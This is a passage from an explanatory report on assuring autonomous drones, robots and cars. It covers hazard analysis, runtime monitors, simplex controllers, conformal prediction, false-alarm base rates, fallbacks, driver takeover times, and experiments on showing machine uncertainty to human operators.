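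Larwood and colleagues do not claim their questions are exhaustive, and they offer no fixed procedure for tracing failures. They intend the method to supplement conventional safety and human-factors work. Its main attraction is that a team can use it with little more than a diagram, before anyone has built the machine.

### Getting the scenarios into the model

Listing a scenario does not help a proof unless the model also includes it. Cody Fleming's group at Iowa State University therefore developed STPA+, a method for correcting the design model before running an automated safety analysis.

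As Neogi and colleagues describe it, the method looks for three sources of omission. The safety constraint may be wrong. For example, a rule that drones need 30% charge to take off doesn't account for a worn battery delivering less energy than a new one at the same reading. The model of the process may have the wrong limits, perhaps because it covers only light winds. Or the controller's design may be inadequate, with no response for when an operator doesn't answer.

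Neogi and colleagues warn that a model treated as the "single source of truth" can become a common cause of failure. If the designers and the safety analysts both work from a diagram that leaves out the operator's wind warning, neither group will notice the omission.

### Simulating a day of deliveries

After listing scenarios, the company still has to find out how well a particular division of work would cope with them. Amy Pritchett's group at Pennsylvania State University studied this in the simulation mentioned earlier, in which five drones, one with a degraded battery, deliver cookies on 30 missions (60 flights) in a day.

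The researchers described the work as a set of actions, each with its own timing and information requirements, and assigned these to simulated people and machines with limited capacity. Wherever one agent had the authority to act and another was responsible for the result, the simulation could add a monitoring task for the responsible agent. The researchers compared basic, full and extended forms of monitoring, and varied who held which information and when the checks took place. They measured the workload and how much information each agent needed.

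Neogi and colleagues explain that no form of monitoring was perfect because the agents knew different things, received different information and checked at different times. Results also depended on what counted as a correct alarm. For example, if a worn battery still has enough energy for a short trip, an alarm is false when judged by whether the drone can finish its mission, but correct when judged by how a healthy battery should behave.

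An example with invented numbers shows the effect of timing. Suppose a degraded battery holds 10 percentage points less energy than a healthy one, and the company sets its alarm so that 5% of healthy batteries trigger it. A check during morning maintenance that estimates the available energy with a standard error of 5 points will catch about 64% of degraded batteries. A check just before take-off, with a standard error of 2.5 points, will catch about 99%, but by then there may be no time to fit another battery. Either check would produce about three false alarms in a day of 60 flights if every battery were healthy.

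Monitoring also gave the agents more work and more information to exchange, and when workload rose, some checks came too late to be useful. A more thorough check can therefore give worse results. If the drones make 60 flights in ten hours, the operator has ten minutes for each, and other tasks might take seven of them. A two-minute check that catches 80% of weak batteries fits into the remaining three minutes. With a four-minute check that catches 95%, the operator could complete the check for only three flights in four and would catch about 71% of weak batteries overall.

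Pritchett has since argued for giving the machine part of this job. In a talk reported in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026), she criticised designs in which the machine cannot recognise its own limits and ask for help, so a supervisor has to wait for something to go wrong. A drone that reports an unexpected drop in voltage would save the operator many routine checks, but its sensor would still need an independent check.

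### Missing hazards and simulated people

The company cannot learn how often its real team will fail from either a list of scenarios or a simulation. STPA can establish that a late approval is possible, but not how often it will happen. A simulation produces rates, but they depend on the rates the researchers assume. If they assume that operators notice 90% of alarms and that figure is wrong, running more simulated days will not correct the error.

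The list may also be incomplete. Neogi and colleagues say that no design process will ever identify all the hazards in a complex system whose surroundings keep changing. Analysts can roughly estimate how many they have missed, using the method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose two groups study the drone operation separately and find 40 and 30 scenarios, with 24 on both lists. The second group found 60% of the first group's scenarios. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 30 scenarios are 60% of a total of 50. The two groups have found 46 between them, which leaves about four. But people with similar training tend to overlook the same things. If these two groups did, the overlap is misleadingly large and more than four scenarios are missing.

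Analysts can also lack facts about the system itself. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applied three systems-safety methods to an AI coding agent inside a leading AI company. It took each analysis as far as public information allowed, then specified what the company would have to disclose to continue it. This is a sensible way to deal with incomplete information because a regulator can then ask for the specific facts that are missing.

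Simulating operators is also difficult because even specialists describe human monitoring differently. Pritchett said in her talk that "human operators are poor monitors" and referred to a report from 1951. Neogi and colleagues cite what appears to be the same report, but stress that it called people poor *passive* monitors, not poor monitors in general. If the weakness comes from passive watching, an operator's chance of noticing a fault depends on the design of the job, so researchers cannot measure it in one arrangement and reuse it to simulate another.

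An operator's chance of noticing a failure may also depend on how reliable the machine was to begin with. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people used a decision aid that could become less reliable without warning. They were more likely to report a failure when the loss of reliability was larger and when they had used the aid for longer. When the loss was small, they were less likely to report it if the aid had started at 90% reliability than if it had started at 75%. A simulation that gives the operator a fixed chance of noticing would leave out this effect, and might make a slow decline in a very reliable drone look safer than it is.

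Real operators can also do better than simulated ones. According to Pritchett, pilots face a technical problem on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights and usually deal with it as part of their routine work. Neogi and colleagues note that researchers have collected little data on how people manage this, since they have mostly studied errors. A real operator might notice that one drone keeps coming back with less charge than the others and ask a mechanic to look at it, even though the simulation didn't include that task.

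## Tests of monitors that act during operation

Hazard analysis cannot foresee everything that can happen to a delivery drone, and its operator will not spot every fault in time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that neither testing nor verification before release can guarantee that a system with learned components will behave only in ways its designers anticipated. Engineers can therefore add a *runtime monitor*, which checks during operation whether the system is still within conditions that its designers assumed to be safe, and a *fallback*, which is a safer behavior for the machine to switch to when it isn't.

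With a monitor, engineers have to show that it will detect trouble early enough and that the fallback will then work, rather than prove that everything the drone's software might do is safe. This is often much easier, but still demanding.

### A simple controller in reserve

The best-known arrangement is the *simplex architecture*. A high-performance controller that has not been shown to be safe normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simpler, verified controller when danger is near. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating software while a system was running.

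Suppose a drone is flying towards a wall at 10 metres a second. The simple controller can only brake, at 4 metres per second squared, and takes half a second to start. The distance the drone needs to stop is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 10 × 0.5 + 10²/(2 × 4) = 17.5 metres

The monitor must therefore switch to the simple controller before the wall is 17.5 metres away. It can switch back once the drone is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes. This method is attractive because the proof holds whatever the high-performance controller does, but the proof also depends on the braking figure. If a tailwind cuts the deceleration to 3 metres per second squared, a drone that starts to react at 17.5 metres will hit the wall at 5 metres per second, even though the monitor and the simple controller both worked as designed.

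Engineers can allow for the strongest tailwind, but the monitor will then interrupt more flights that would have been fine. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) explains that the high-performance controller can use only those states from which the simple one can provably recover. The paper's design for mobile robots enlarges this set of states by choosing between several simple controllers to suit current conditions, and it kept the system safe when the researchers injected faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) mentions another variant, in which the simple controller sends some information to the high-performance one to avoid unnecessary switching.

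A *safety filter* intervenes more gently, by changing each command as little as possible:

choose the safe command *u* that minimises (*u* − *u*proposed)²

Ten metres from the wall, the drone can stop in time if it flies no faster than about 7.2 metres a second. The filter reduces a command of 9 metres a second to 7.2 and leaves a command of 5 unchanged. Jäger and colleagues note that filters have to compute the correction while the machine is moving and can make it *chatter*, or alternate rapidly between commands.

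Both methods protect only against dangers that engineers designed the check to detect. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave simulated cars faulty commands, such as one to skip a required checkpoint. Over 108 runs, a simplex monitor that checked only for immediate driving dangers detected none of these faults, and the cars completed 44% of their missions, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that checked the car's current progress detected a problem in 41% of runs, but it often intervened too late, so the success rate stayed at 44%. A monitor that predicted the consequences of each command before the car carried it out detected a problem in 59% of runs and raised the success rate to 73%.

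### Leaving the operational design domain

Some monitors directly check whether a vehicle is within the limits of its operational design domain. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), engineers who argue that a vehicle can leave this domain safely must show that it classifies each condition correctly, recognises when it has left the domain and responds suitably. One suggestion is to track how often the vehicle fails to detect snowfall in service. This is sensible because a rule against flying in snow works only if the vehicle detects the snow.

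The usual response is a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, such as slowing down and pulling over, which should end in a *minimal risk condition*, such as being stopped on the hard shoulder with hazard lights on. The vehicle can also act before it reaches a limit. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research on vehicles that restrict their own behaviour as they approach the edge of the domain. For example, a drone might accept only short trips once the wind reaches 80% of the drone's limit.

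Wind speed is easy to compare with a limit, but it is much harder to tell whether the drone's software can interpret a camera image.

### Unfamiliar inputs

*Out-of-distribution detection* looks for inputs unlike those in the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) use road signs to explain how this differs from checking the design domain. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the car may misread it because the training data contained few examples. If the car fails to learn a sign that was in the training data, the problem lies in the model.

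*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes how engineers can look for unfamiliar inputs by training an *ensemble*, a group of models that do the same job, and comparing their outputs. If five models' estimates of the distance to a landing pad all fall between 9.8 and 10.2 metres, the image is probably familiar. If the estimates range from 4 to 19 metres, the drone should not land. But models trained on the same images may all make the same mistake, and then their outputs will agree.

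A single model can also report its own uncertainty. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, warn that such a model may be highly confident and badly wrong when an image is unfamiliar. They therefore adapted a check from satellite navigation. Their model locates known points on a runway, such as its corners, and estimates its uncertainty about each. The software then calculates the aircraft position that best fits these points, and where the points should appear from that position. If the located and expected points differ by more than the stated uncertainties allow, the software rejects the result. This check catches a single misplaced corner well, but it would miss an error that moved all the corners as a real change of position would, because they would still match a single aircraft position.

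*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three monitors for a small neural network used in aircraft landing. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images, which showed 79 runways it had not seen in training. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the design domain, another checked the image's general appearance, such as its brightness, and the third checked patterns inside the network. The last column of the table is derived from these results.

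| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Correct results rejected, as a share of all images | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Design domain | 23% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image appearance | 20% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Inside the network | 20% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The monitors caught different errors, so together they caught nearly half of all errors. But they rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. An aircraft that relied on the accepted images would have been wrong almost as often as before. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors to illustrate each category, so more advanced monitors may well perform better.

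Another test used deliberately corrupted images. With the thickest fog, the appearance monitor caught 96% of the errors but also rejected 94% of the images that the network had read correctly. With medium frosted blur, it caught only about 16% of the errors. How unfamiliar an image looks is therefore a rather poor guide to whether the network will misread it.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

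Each of these monitors needs a threshold for raising an alarm. *Conformal prediction*, a popular way to set one, provides a guarantee without assuming any particular distribution of errors.

Suppose software predicts how much charge a delivery will use. The company takes 99 flights that were not used to develop the software and ranks their prediction errors by size. The 90th smallest is, say, 4 percentage points of charge. For a new flight, the company then reports the prediction plus or minus 4 points. If the new flight is *exchangeable* with the other 99, meaning that any order of the 100 flights is equally likely, its error is equally likely to take each of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90.

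In general, engineers choose an acceptable miss rate α and use the error ranked (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, among *n* calibration cases. If the new case is exchangeable with those cases, then

P(the prediction set contains the truth) ≥ 1 − α

This probability is an average over all kinds of flight. Suppose 80% of the calibration flights were calm and 20% were windy, and the range contains the true figure on 95% of calm flights but only 70% of windy ones. The average is the promised 90%. If 60% of flights are windy in winter, the average falls to 80%, and the miss rate doubles from 10% to 20%. Winter flights are no longer exchangeable with the calibration flights, even though neither kind of flight has become harder to predict. An easier mix would make the range wider than necessary, as *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains.

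The effect of distribution shift on coverage is hard to predict. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain tasks before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage hardly changed in some tasks but fell by more than 70% in others. Standard statistical tests detected the shift in all eight tasks but gave little indication of where coverage would fall sharply. Shift can also raise coverage above its target. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), limits calibrated for 90% coverage on slow vehicles covered 99.8% of cases with fast ones, whose paths were straighter.

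The company's response to a prediction can also break the guarantee. If it makes the drones keep further from buildings, they will fly different routes, and the errors from earlier flights may no longer represent those on new ones. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this problem for groups of machines that update their safety margins, and adjusts the calculation to allow for it.

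### Tests on robots

Robot failures are scarce and varied, so researchers often calibrate a monitor only on successful runs. This limits its false alarm rate, but *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that such calibration does not guarantee that the monitor will detect failures.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor on a two-armed robot that plugs in data-centre cables, steered by a technician more than 7,000 miles away. The researchers trained a model on normal runs to predict what the cameras and joint sensors would register next, and treated high uncertainty as a sign of failure. The monitor correctly classified 95.1% of failed runs and 87.9% of normal ones, and produced more than nine scores a second. In one example, the model's uncertainty rose sharply before the robot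 dropped a cable.

These results are promising, but they come from nine failed runs and seven normal ones. The researchers also had only seven normal runs for calibration, too few for conformal prediction to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 8. Guaranteeing a rate of 1 in 100 would require at least 99 normal runs. Ward and colleagues add that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in the operator's behaviour can all invalidate the guarantee.

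A larger test, in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), covered five tasks, two of them on real robots. The monitor, called FIPER, raises an alarm only if the camera images are unfamiliar and the robot's possible next actions are unusually scattered. It detected 91% of failures, on average about 30% of the way into a run, but also raised an alarm on 35% of successful runs. When either sign was enough for an alarm, it detected every failure but raised an alarm on 95% of successful runs.

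FIPER achieved its best results with a threshold that the conformal guarantee does not cover. With a threshold that the guarantee covers, the monitor detected 72% of failures, on average nearly halfway through a run. It also raised false alarms on 16% of successful runs, although the researchers had calibrated it for a rate of 1% to 10%. The tests included successful runs in unfamiliar conditions, which the guarantee does not cover.

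A more basic problem with how researchers score these monitors is that many tests end a run when the robot succeeds but let a failed run continue until time runs out. An alarm that goes off after a fixed time will therefore catch most failures without using a camera. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared FIPER with such an alarm, scoring each by the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes in which it stayed silent. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, the timed alarm scored 97% and FIPER 71%. In a separate experiment with 816 new runs, changing only the rule for ending a run raised the timed alarm's score from 50%, which is chance level, to 96.5%.

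FIPER did better when early alarms counted for more, and the clock never scored significantly higher on that measure. But among runs of the block-pushing task that were still going after a quarter of the maximum time, FIPER scored only 53%. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet established that these monitors give useful early warning. One reason is that most datasets do not record when a failure begins. For *FailureSpot* (2026), researchers had to mark this moment by going through each run frame by frame. Without that label, it is unclear whether an alarm 30% of the way into a run came before the robot's mistake or well after it.

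Once a monitor controls a real machine, its false alarms become harder to count. If a drone lands whenever the alarm goes off, its operator never finds out which flights could have continued safely. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes one way around this problem. Researchers record simulated runs without the monitor, then replay them with it.

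### Why most alarms may be false

Even a much better monitor than these would raise mostly false alarms if real trouble is rare. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is outside the drones' design domain. The monitor catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm in 2% of the others. In 100,000 situations, the totals would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 95 | 5 | 100 |
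| Inside the domain | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms (4.5%) are real. An operator who checks every alarm has a 39% chance of finding that the next 20 are all false. If each check takes two minutes, the operator will spend about 70 hours checking alarms, including about 67 hours on false ones.

An operator in this position could reasonably come to expect the next alarm to be false and start ignoring alarms, which is the disuse described earlier. If the operator ignores three alarms in ten, real and false alike, the team will respond to about 67% of dangerous situations instead of 95%, even though the monitor's test results will be unchanged.

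Even if the monitor caught all 100 dangerous situations, the alarms would be hardly more believable, since only 4.8% would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% instead would raise this share to 49%. The company could also add a second check with the same error rates and alert the operator only when both agree. If their errors were independent, 69% of the remaining alarms would be real, but the team would miss ten dangerous situations instead of five. The improvement will be smaller if fog causes errors in both checks. Showing the operator the uncertainty in the monitor's output might also help, though only experiments with people can establish that.

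The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often runs fail. FIPER's figures come from tests with many deliberately difficult runs. If only 1 run in 1,000 failed and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, about 1 alarm in 385 would be real.

### When there is no safe fallback

The company could avoid tiring the operator by making the drone land automatically at every alarm, but landing in an unplanned place carries its own risk. Suppose flights inside the domain are harmless, continuing to fly outside it injures someone with probability *p*, and an unplanned landing does so with probability *q*. In the example, automatic landing prevents 95*p* injuries and causes 2,093*q*. It therefore makes the operation safer only if *p* is more than 22 times *q*.

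Stopping is not always the safest choice for a car either. *Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that stopping in a motorway lane is usually unsafe, while stopping on the hard shoulder usually involves the least risk. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stopped car relies on everyone else to adapt to it, and that driverless cars have sometimes blocked emergency vehicles. A car has to assess its surroundings to find a better place to stop, as *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) stresses. It may be unable to do so if a failed camera triggered the manoeuvre.

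Aircraft have even fewer options, because a drone that hovers is still using its battery. Early in a flight it can return to base. Later it may be able to reach only an emergency site, and after that it has to land wherever it is. A monitor therefore has to check both that the drone is safe now and that a safe fallback will still be available after the next manoeuvre.

Sometimes the fallback is a difficult autonomous task. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no GPS and the radio signal may fail. It cannot just land and wait for help, so engineers enabled it to retrace its path and land safely. They then had to analyse the hazards of the return flight, which included collisions and an explosion. Such a fallback may weaken the simplex argument, which works best when the fallback is much simpler than the software it replaces.

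### Handing control to a person

The other common fallback is a human driver or operator. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 publications on how long drivers need to take over from an automated car, measured from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One earlier analysis it cites found that average times in different studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Another, of 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, found an average of 1.14 seconds, so results from simulators may not carry over to real cars.

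The average takeover time is a poor guide to how much time drivers should get, because a minority take much longer. Suppose takeover times have a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. Half of drivers will respond within 2.4 seconds, but about 7.5% will need more than 5 seconds and 1% more than 7.9. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 237 metres in 7.9 seconds. By then, the driver has only begun to steer or brake and may not yet understand what is wrong.

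Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve when drivers have more time than they need to respond to a request, but get worse if the time is unnecessarily long. A study they cite suggests that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer. This seems sensible but requires data on how that driver responds in similar situations.

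A drone operator may also receive several requests at once. Drones in the same district fly in the same weather, so a sudden storm could trigger alarms on eight of them together. If the operator needs 20 seconds for each, the last request will take 2 minutes and 40 seconds to resolve, and that drone has to be able to keep itself safe until then.

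## Controlled experiments on telling people about uncertainty

A drone's monitor can estimate how uncertain the drone's software is, and a display can show the operator that estimate. Designers hope operators will then rely on the drone when it is right and step in when it is wrong. Testing the monitor cannot show whether operators do this, so researchers have run experiments with people.

A display can improve one outcome and worsen another, and these experiments differ in which outcomes they measure. Some measure how much people say they trust the machine. Others measure how often people accept its correct recommendations and how often they reject its wrong ones, or how well the person and machine perform together. Many also measure workload and decision time.

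Suppose a drone recommends taking off 1,000 times and is right 900 times. With a plain display, operators accept 90% of the right recommendations and reject 40% of the wrong ones, so they decide correctly 850 times. A new display adds an uncertainty warning to every recommendation, which makes operators more cautious. They now accept 80% of the right recommendations and reject 50% of the wrong ones. They catch ten more mistakes but cancel 90 more good flights, so their correct decisions fall to 770. The new display may still be safer if a bad flight does much more harm than a cancelled one, but it has not made operators any better at telling good recommendations from bad. A display that did could raise both percentages.

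### Transparency for operators of uncrewed vehicles

According to Mehrotra and colleagues, Bauhs and Cooke reported in 1994 that giving people information about an expert system helped them judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed the *situation awareness-based agent transparency* model, or SAT, as a guide to what a machine should show its operator. At level 1, the display shows the machine's current action and its goal. Level 2 adds its reasoning, and level 3 adds its predictions and how uncertain they are. A drone's display might show that the drone is diverting to site B (level 1) because site A is too windy (level 2), and that its predicted charge on landing is 18% but could be as low as 11% (level 3). Chen and colleagues did not think operators always need all three levels. In an emergency, the action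 and its predicted result may be enough.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), written for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, reviewed the five experiments on levels of transparency published by then. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reported the clearest result. Participants directed several uncrewed vehicles and chose between two plans, one of them recommended by a software agent. The fullest display included warnings such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

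| Information shown | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Adding information about uncertainty hardly changed how often people accepted good advice, but it cut their acceptance of bad advice from 33% to 19%. It had no apparent effect on response time or workload. This is good evidence that showing uncertainty can help, though the experiment did not test showing it without reasoning. The warnings also named a cause, such as fog, that people could weigh against the mission, so a bare "70% confident" might not have worked as well.

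The other experiments were less encouraging. In one by Selkowitz and colleagues, showing an agent's reasoning and predictions improved people's awareness of the situation, but the improvement disappeared when the display also included uncertainty. Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy with advice from an agent. A short explanation, such as dense fog on the route, led participants to accept fewer wrong recommendations. Adding the time of the fog report cancelled this benefit, perhaps because people did not know how to interpret an hour-old report. Helldin's 2014 thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, found that transparency could help operators perform better and calibrate their trust, but might also increase their workload and slow their decisions.

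Results conflict on whether showing uncertainty raises stated trust. Bhaskara reports that trust rose in Mercado and colleagues' experiment only when the display included uncertainty, whereas in Selkowitz and colleagues' experiment, displaying reasoning raised trust and adding uncertainty did not raise it further. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, which covers two experiments based on the SAT model, also found that adding uncertainty did not raise trust further.

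This conflict matters less for safety than it seems, because a good display should lower trust when the machine is about to make a mistake. A questionnaire at the end of a session cannot show whether trust fell at the right moments. In *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, a survey of ways for machines to influence trust, Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) therefore recommend calibrating people's behaviour rather than their reported trust. They cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people tended to report more trust after getting feedback on a system's performance, but did not behave accordingly.

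### Machines that assess their own competence

A machine can report its uncertainty usefully only if it can estimate its own chances of success. In 2019 the US defence research agency DARPA began its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme to build systems that assess how well they can do a task and express this in terms people understand. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues worked on a related idea, *machine self-confidence*, which they broke into several questions. These include whether the machine has interpreted its instructions correctly, whether its model fits the world, how good its planning method is, how likely its plan is to give an acceptable result, and whether similar tasks have gone well before.

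To answer the question about results, the machine can simulate its plan many times and compare the outcomes with a minimum standard. A drone that must land with at least 20% charge might land with 25% in nine of ten simulated flights and 5% in the tenth. Averaged over all ten flights, the excess is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points and the shortfall is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 points, a ratio of three to one. This ratio gives more weight to a serious shortfall than the 90% success rate does.

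The simulation uses the drone's own model of wind and battery wear, so if the model is wrong, the drone's confidence estimate will be unjustified. Whether the model is right is therefore an important separate question, and a much harder one to answer. Reporting the answers separately could help an operator who has information the drone lacks. For example, the message "The plan works in 90% of simulations, but there is no recent wind data" gives the operator a reason to check the weather.

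Israelsen and Ahmed call such confidence reports "soft assurances", in contrast to the "hard assurances" that engineers and regulators use to certify a system. An operator's display can provide soft assurances without contributing much to certification. To count in a safety case, a confidence report needs evidence that it is accurate and that operators respond to it well.

### A robot that decides when to ask for help

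A machine can use its confidence to decide when to ask for help, instead of displaying it. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, also based this decision on an estimate of how much the operator trusts the machine. Their simulated robot collected objects from grocery shelves while a student watched. The robot succeeded in 97% of attempts when the path was clear and 75% when there were obstacles. The student could interrupt and collect the object with a joystick, and the robot could ask the student to do so.

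The researchers fitted a model of trust to data from 33 students, who each completed 71 trials. Like the earlier model of an operator's attention, it is a partially observable Markov decision process, but its hidden state is the operator's trust, which is either high or low. When there were obstacles, students with high trust let the robot continue 94% of the time, compared with 43% for those with low trust. Failure on an easy object turned high trust into low trust 71% of the time, compared with 33% for a hard object. Success on a hard object turned low trust into high trust 64% of the time, while success on an easy one had no effect on low trust.

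The scoring gave the team 3 points for a successful attempt, 1 for asking for help, 0 if the student interrupted and −4 for a failure. If the student lets the robot continue, an attempt at a hard object is therefore worth

0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points

on average. Asking is worth 1 point, so for a single object it is the better choice if the chance that the student will let the robot continue is below 1/1.25, or 80%. The best policy the researchers calculated was to ask for help with a hard object unless the probability of high trust was above about 0.73, which is almost exactly where the chance of being allowed to continue reaches 80%.

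They tested this policy on 18 other people, who also worked with a robot that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the robot that estimated trust and 69 with the other one. Average scores on a trust questionnaire were 50.7 and 44.9, compared with 44 before the experiment. The experiment did not include a much simpler robot that always asked for help with hard objects. This would have been a useful comparison, because the researchers estimated that asking was worth 1 point per hard object and never asking was worth 1.02. They also estimated that asking restored low trust 13% of the time, but with an uncertainty of 17 percentage points, so asking may not affect trust.

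The policy is worrying for safety-critical work because the robot attempts hard objects when its supervisor trusts it, which is when the supervisor is least likely to catch a mistake. Its chance of failure is 25% whether or not the supervisor trusts it. Attempting hard objects is worthwhile only because a failure loses just 4 points. If a failure lost more than 5, an attempt would be worth less than asking for help, even if the supervisor never interrupted. A drone whose failures could injure someone should ask for help when a landing is difficult, however much the operator trusts it.

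### Confidence scores

Most machines that report uncertainty use a single number, and neural networks are often overconfident. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for this. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right and were immediately told whether their judgement was correct. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time. Four groups saw different kinds of confidence score.

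| AI's confidence | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for scores that were consistently too high or too low, but 44% of those who saw reversed scores failed to learn the pattern. Li and Steyvers described the learning with an equation in *log-odds*, the logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability:

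log-odds(perceived accuracy) = *b* + *w* × log-odds(reported confidence)

Here *b* is general trust in the AI and *w* is sensitivity to its confidence. Both change after each trial in proportion to the difference between what happened and what the person expected. At the start *b* averaged 0.60 and *w* 0.69, so a typical newcomer treated reported confidence of 90% as 89%, but 50% as 65% and 10% as 29%. Newcomers therefore trusted the AI too much when its reported confidence was low.

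A drone operator would find this much harder to learn. The participants saw about 25 mistakes in nine minutes, but if a drone gives bad advice on 1 flight in 100, its operator will need about 2,500 flights to see as many. The error in the drone's confidence may also vary with conditions. If the drone is well calibrated in summer but overconfident in snow, for example, the operator will have to learn a separate correction for each.

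Better calibration by the machine may not be enough either. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) asked 150 people in the United States how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity after seeing a forecast of rain. They compared five types of forecast, each shown to 30 people, and ran a similar experiment on approving loans. Calibration reduced the average gap between the forecast chance of rain and how often it rained from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8, but did not by itself make people follow the forecasts more closely.

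They did so only after a further correction based on *prospect theory*, a psychological account of decisions under risk. According to this theory, people treat a reported probability *p* as if it were

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ)

where this *w* is a weighting function. With the value γ = 0.71 that the researchers used for Americans, a 90% chance feels like 79% and a 5% chance like 11%. Their software therefore displayed a more extreme number than the real probability, so that it would feel right. People's decisions then tracked the forecasts more closely than with any other method. Their stated trust did not differ between methods, which is another reason not to rely on trust questionnaires.

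This correction would be risky for a drone. If the true chance of running out of charge were 5%, the display would show about 2%. Operators who took the number literally would underestimate the danger, as would anyone who later used it in a risk calculation. People can also follow a forecast more closely without making better decisions. Nizri and colleagues cite an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which exaggerating an AI's confidence improved people's accuracy. Exaggeration can help when people underuse good advice, but it would do harm once the advice became unreliable.

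Other recent results are mixed. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment by Y. Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted more of an AI's recommendations when its confidence was high, but did not make better decisions, because they had trouble with the same cases as the AI. It also describes work in which hedged wording lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers without improving accuracy, much like the display that attached a warning to every take-off.

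*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help, and found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. This agrees with Mercado and colleagues' result, since both studies gave people something to check. But in an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explaining an AI's uncertainty changed neither participants' confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI. High certainty from the AI raised their confidence by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. They were almost as confident after wrong advice (about 5.7) as after right advice (about 5.8).

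### Showing several possible answers

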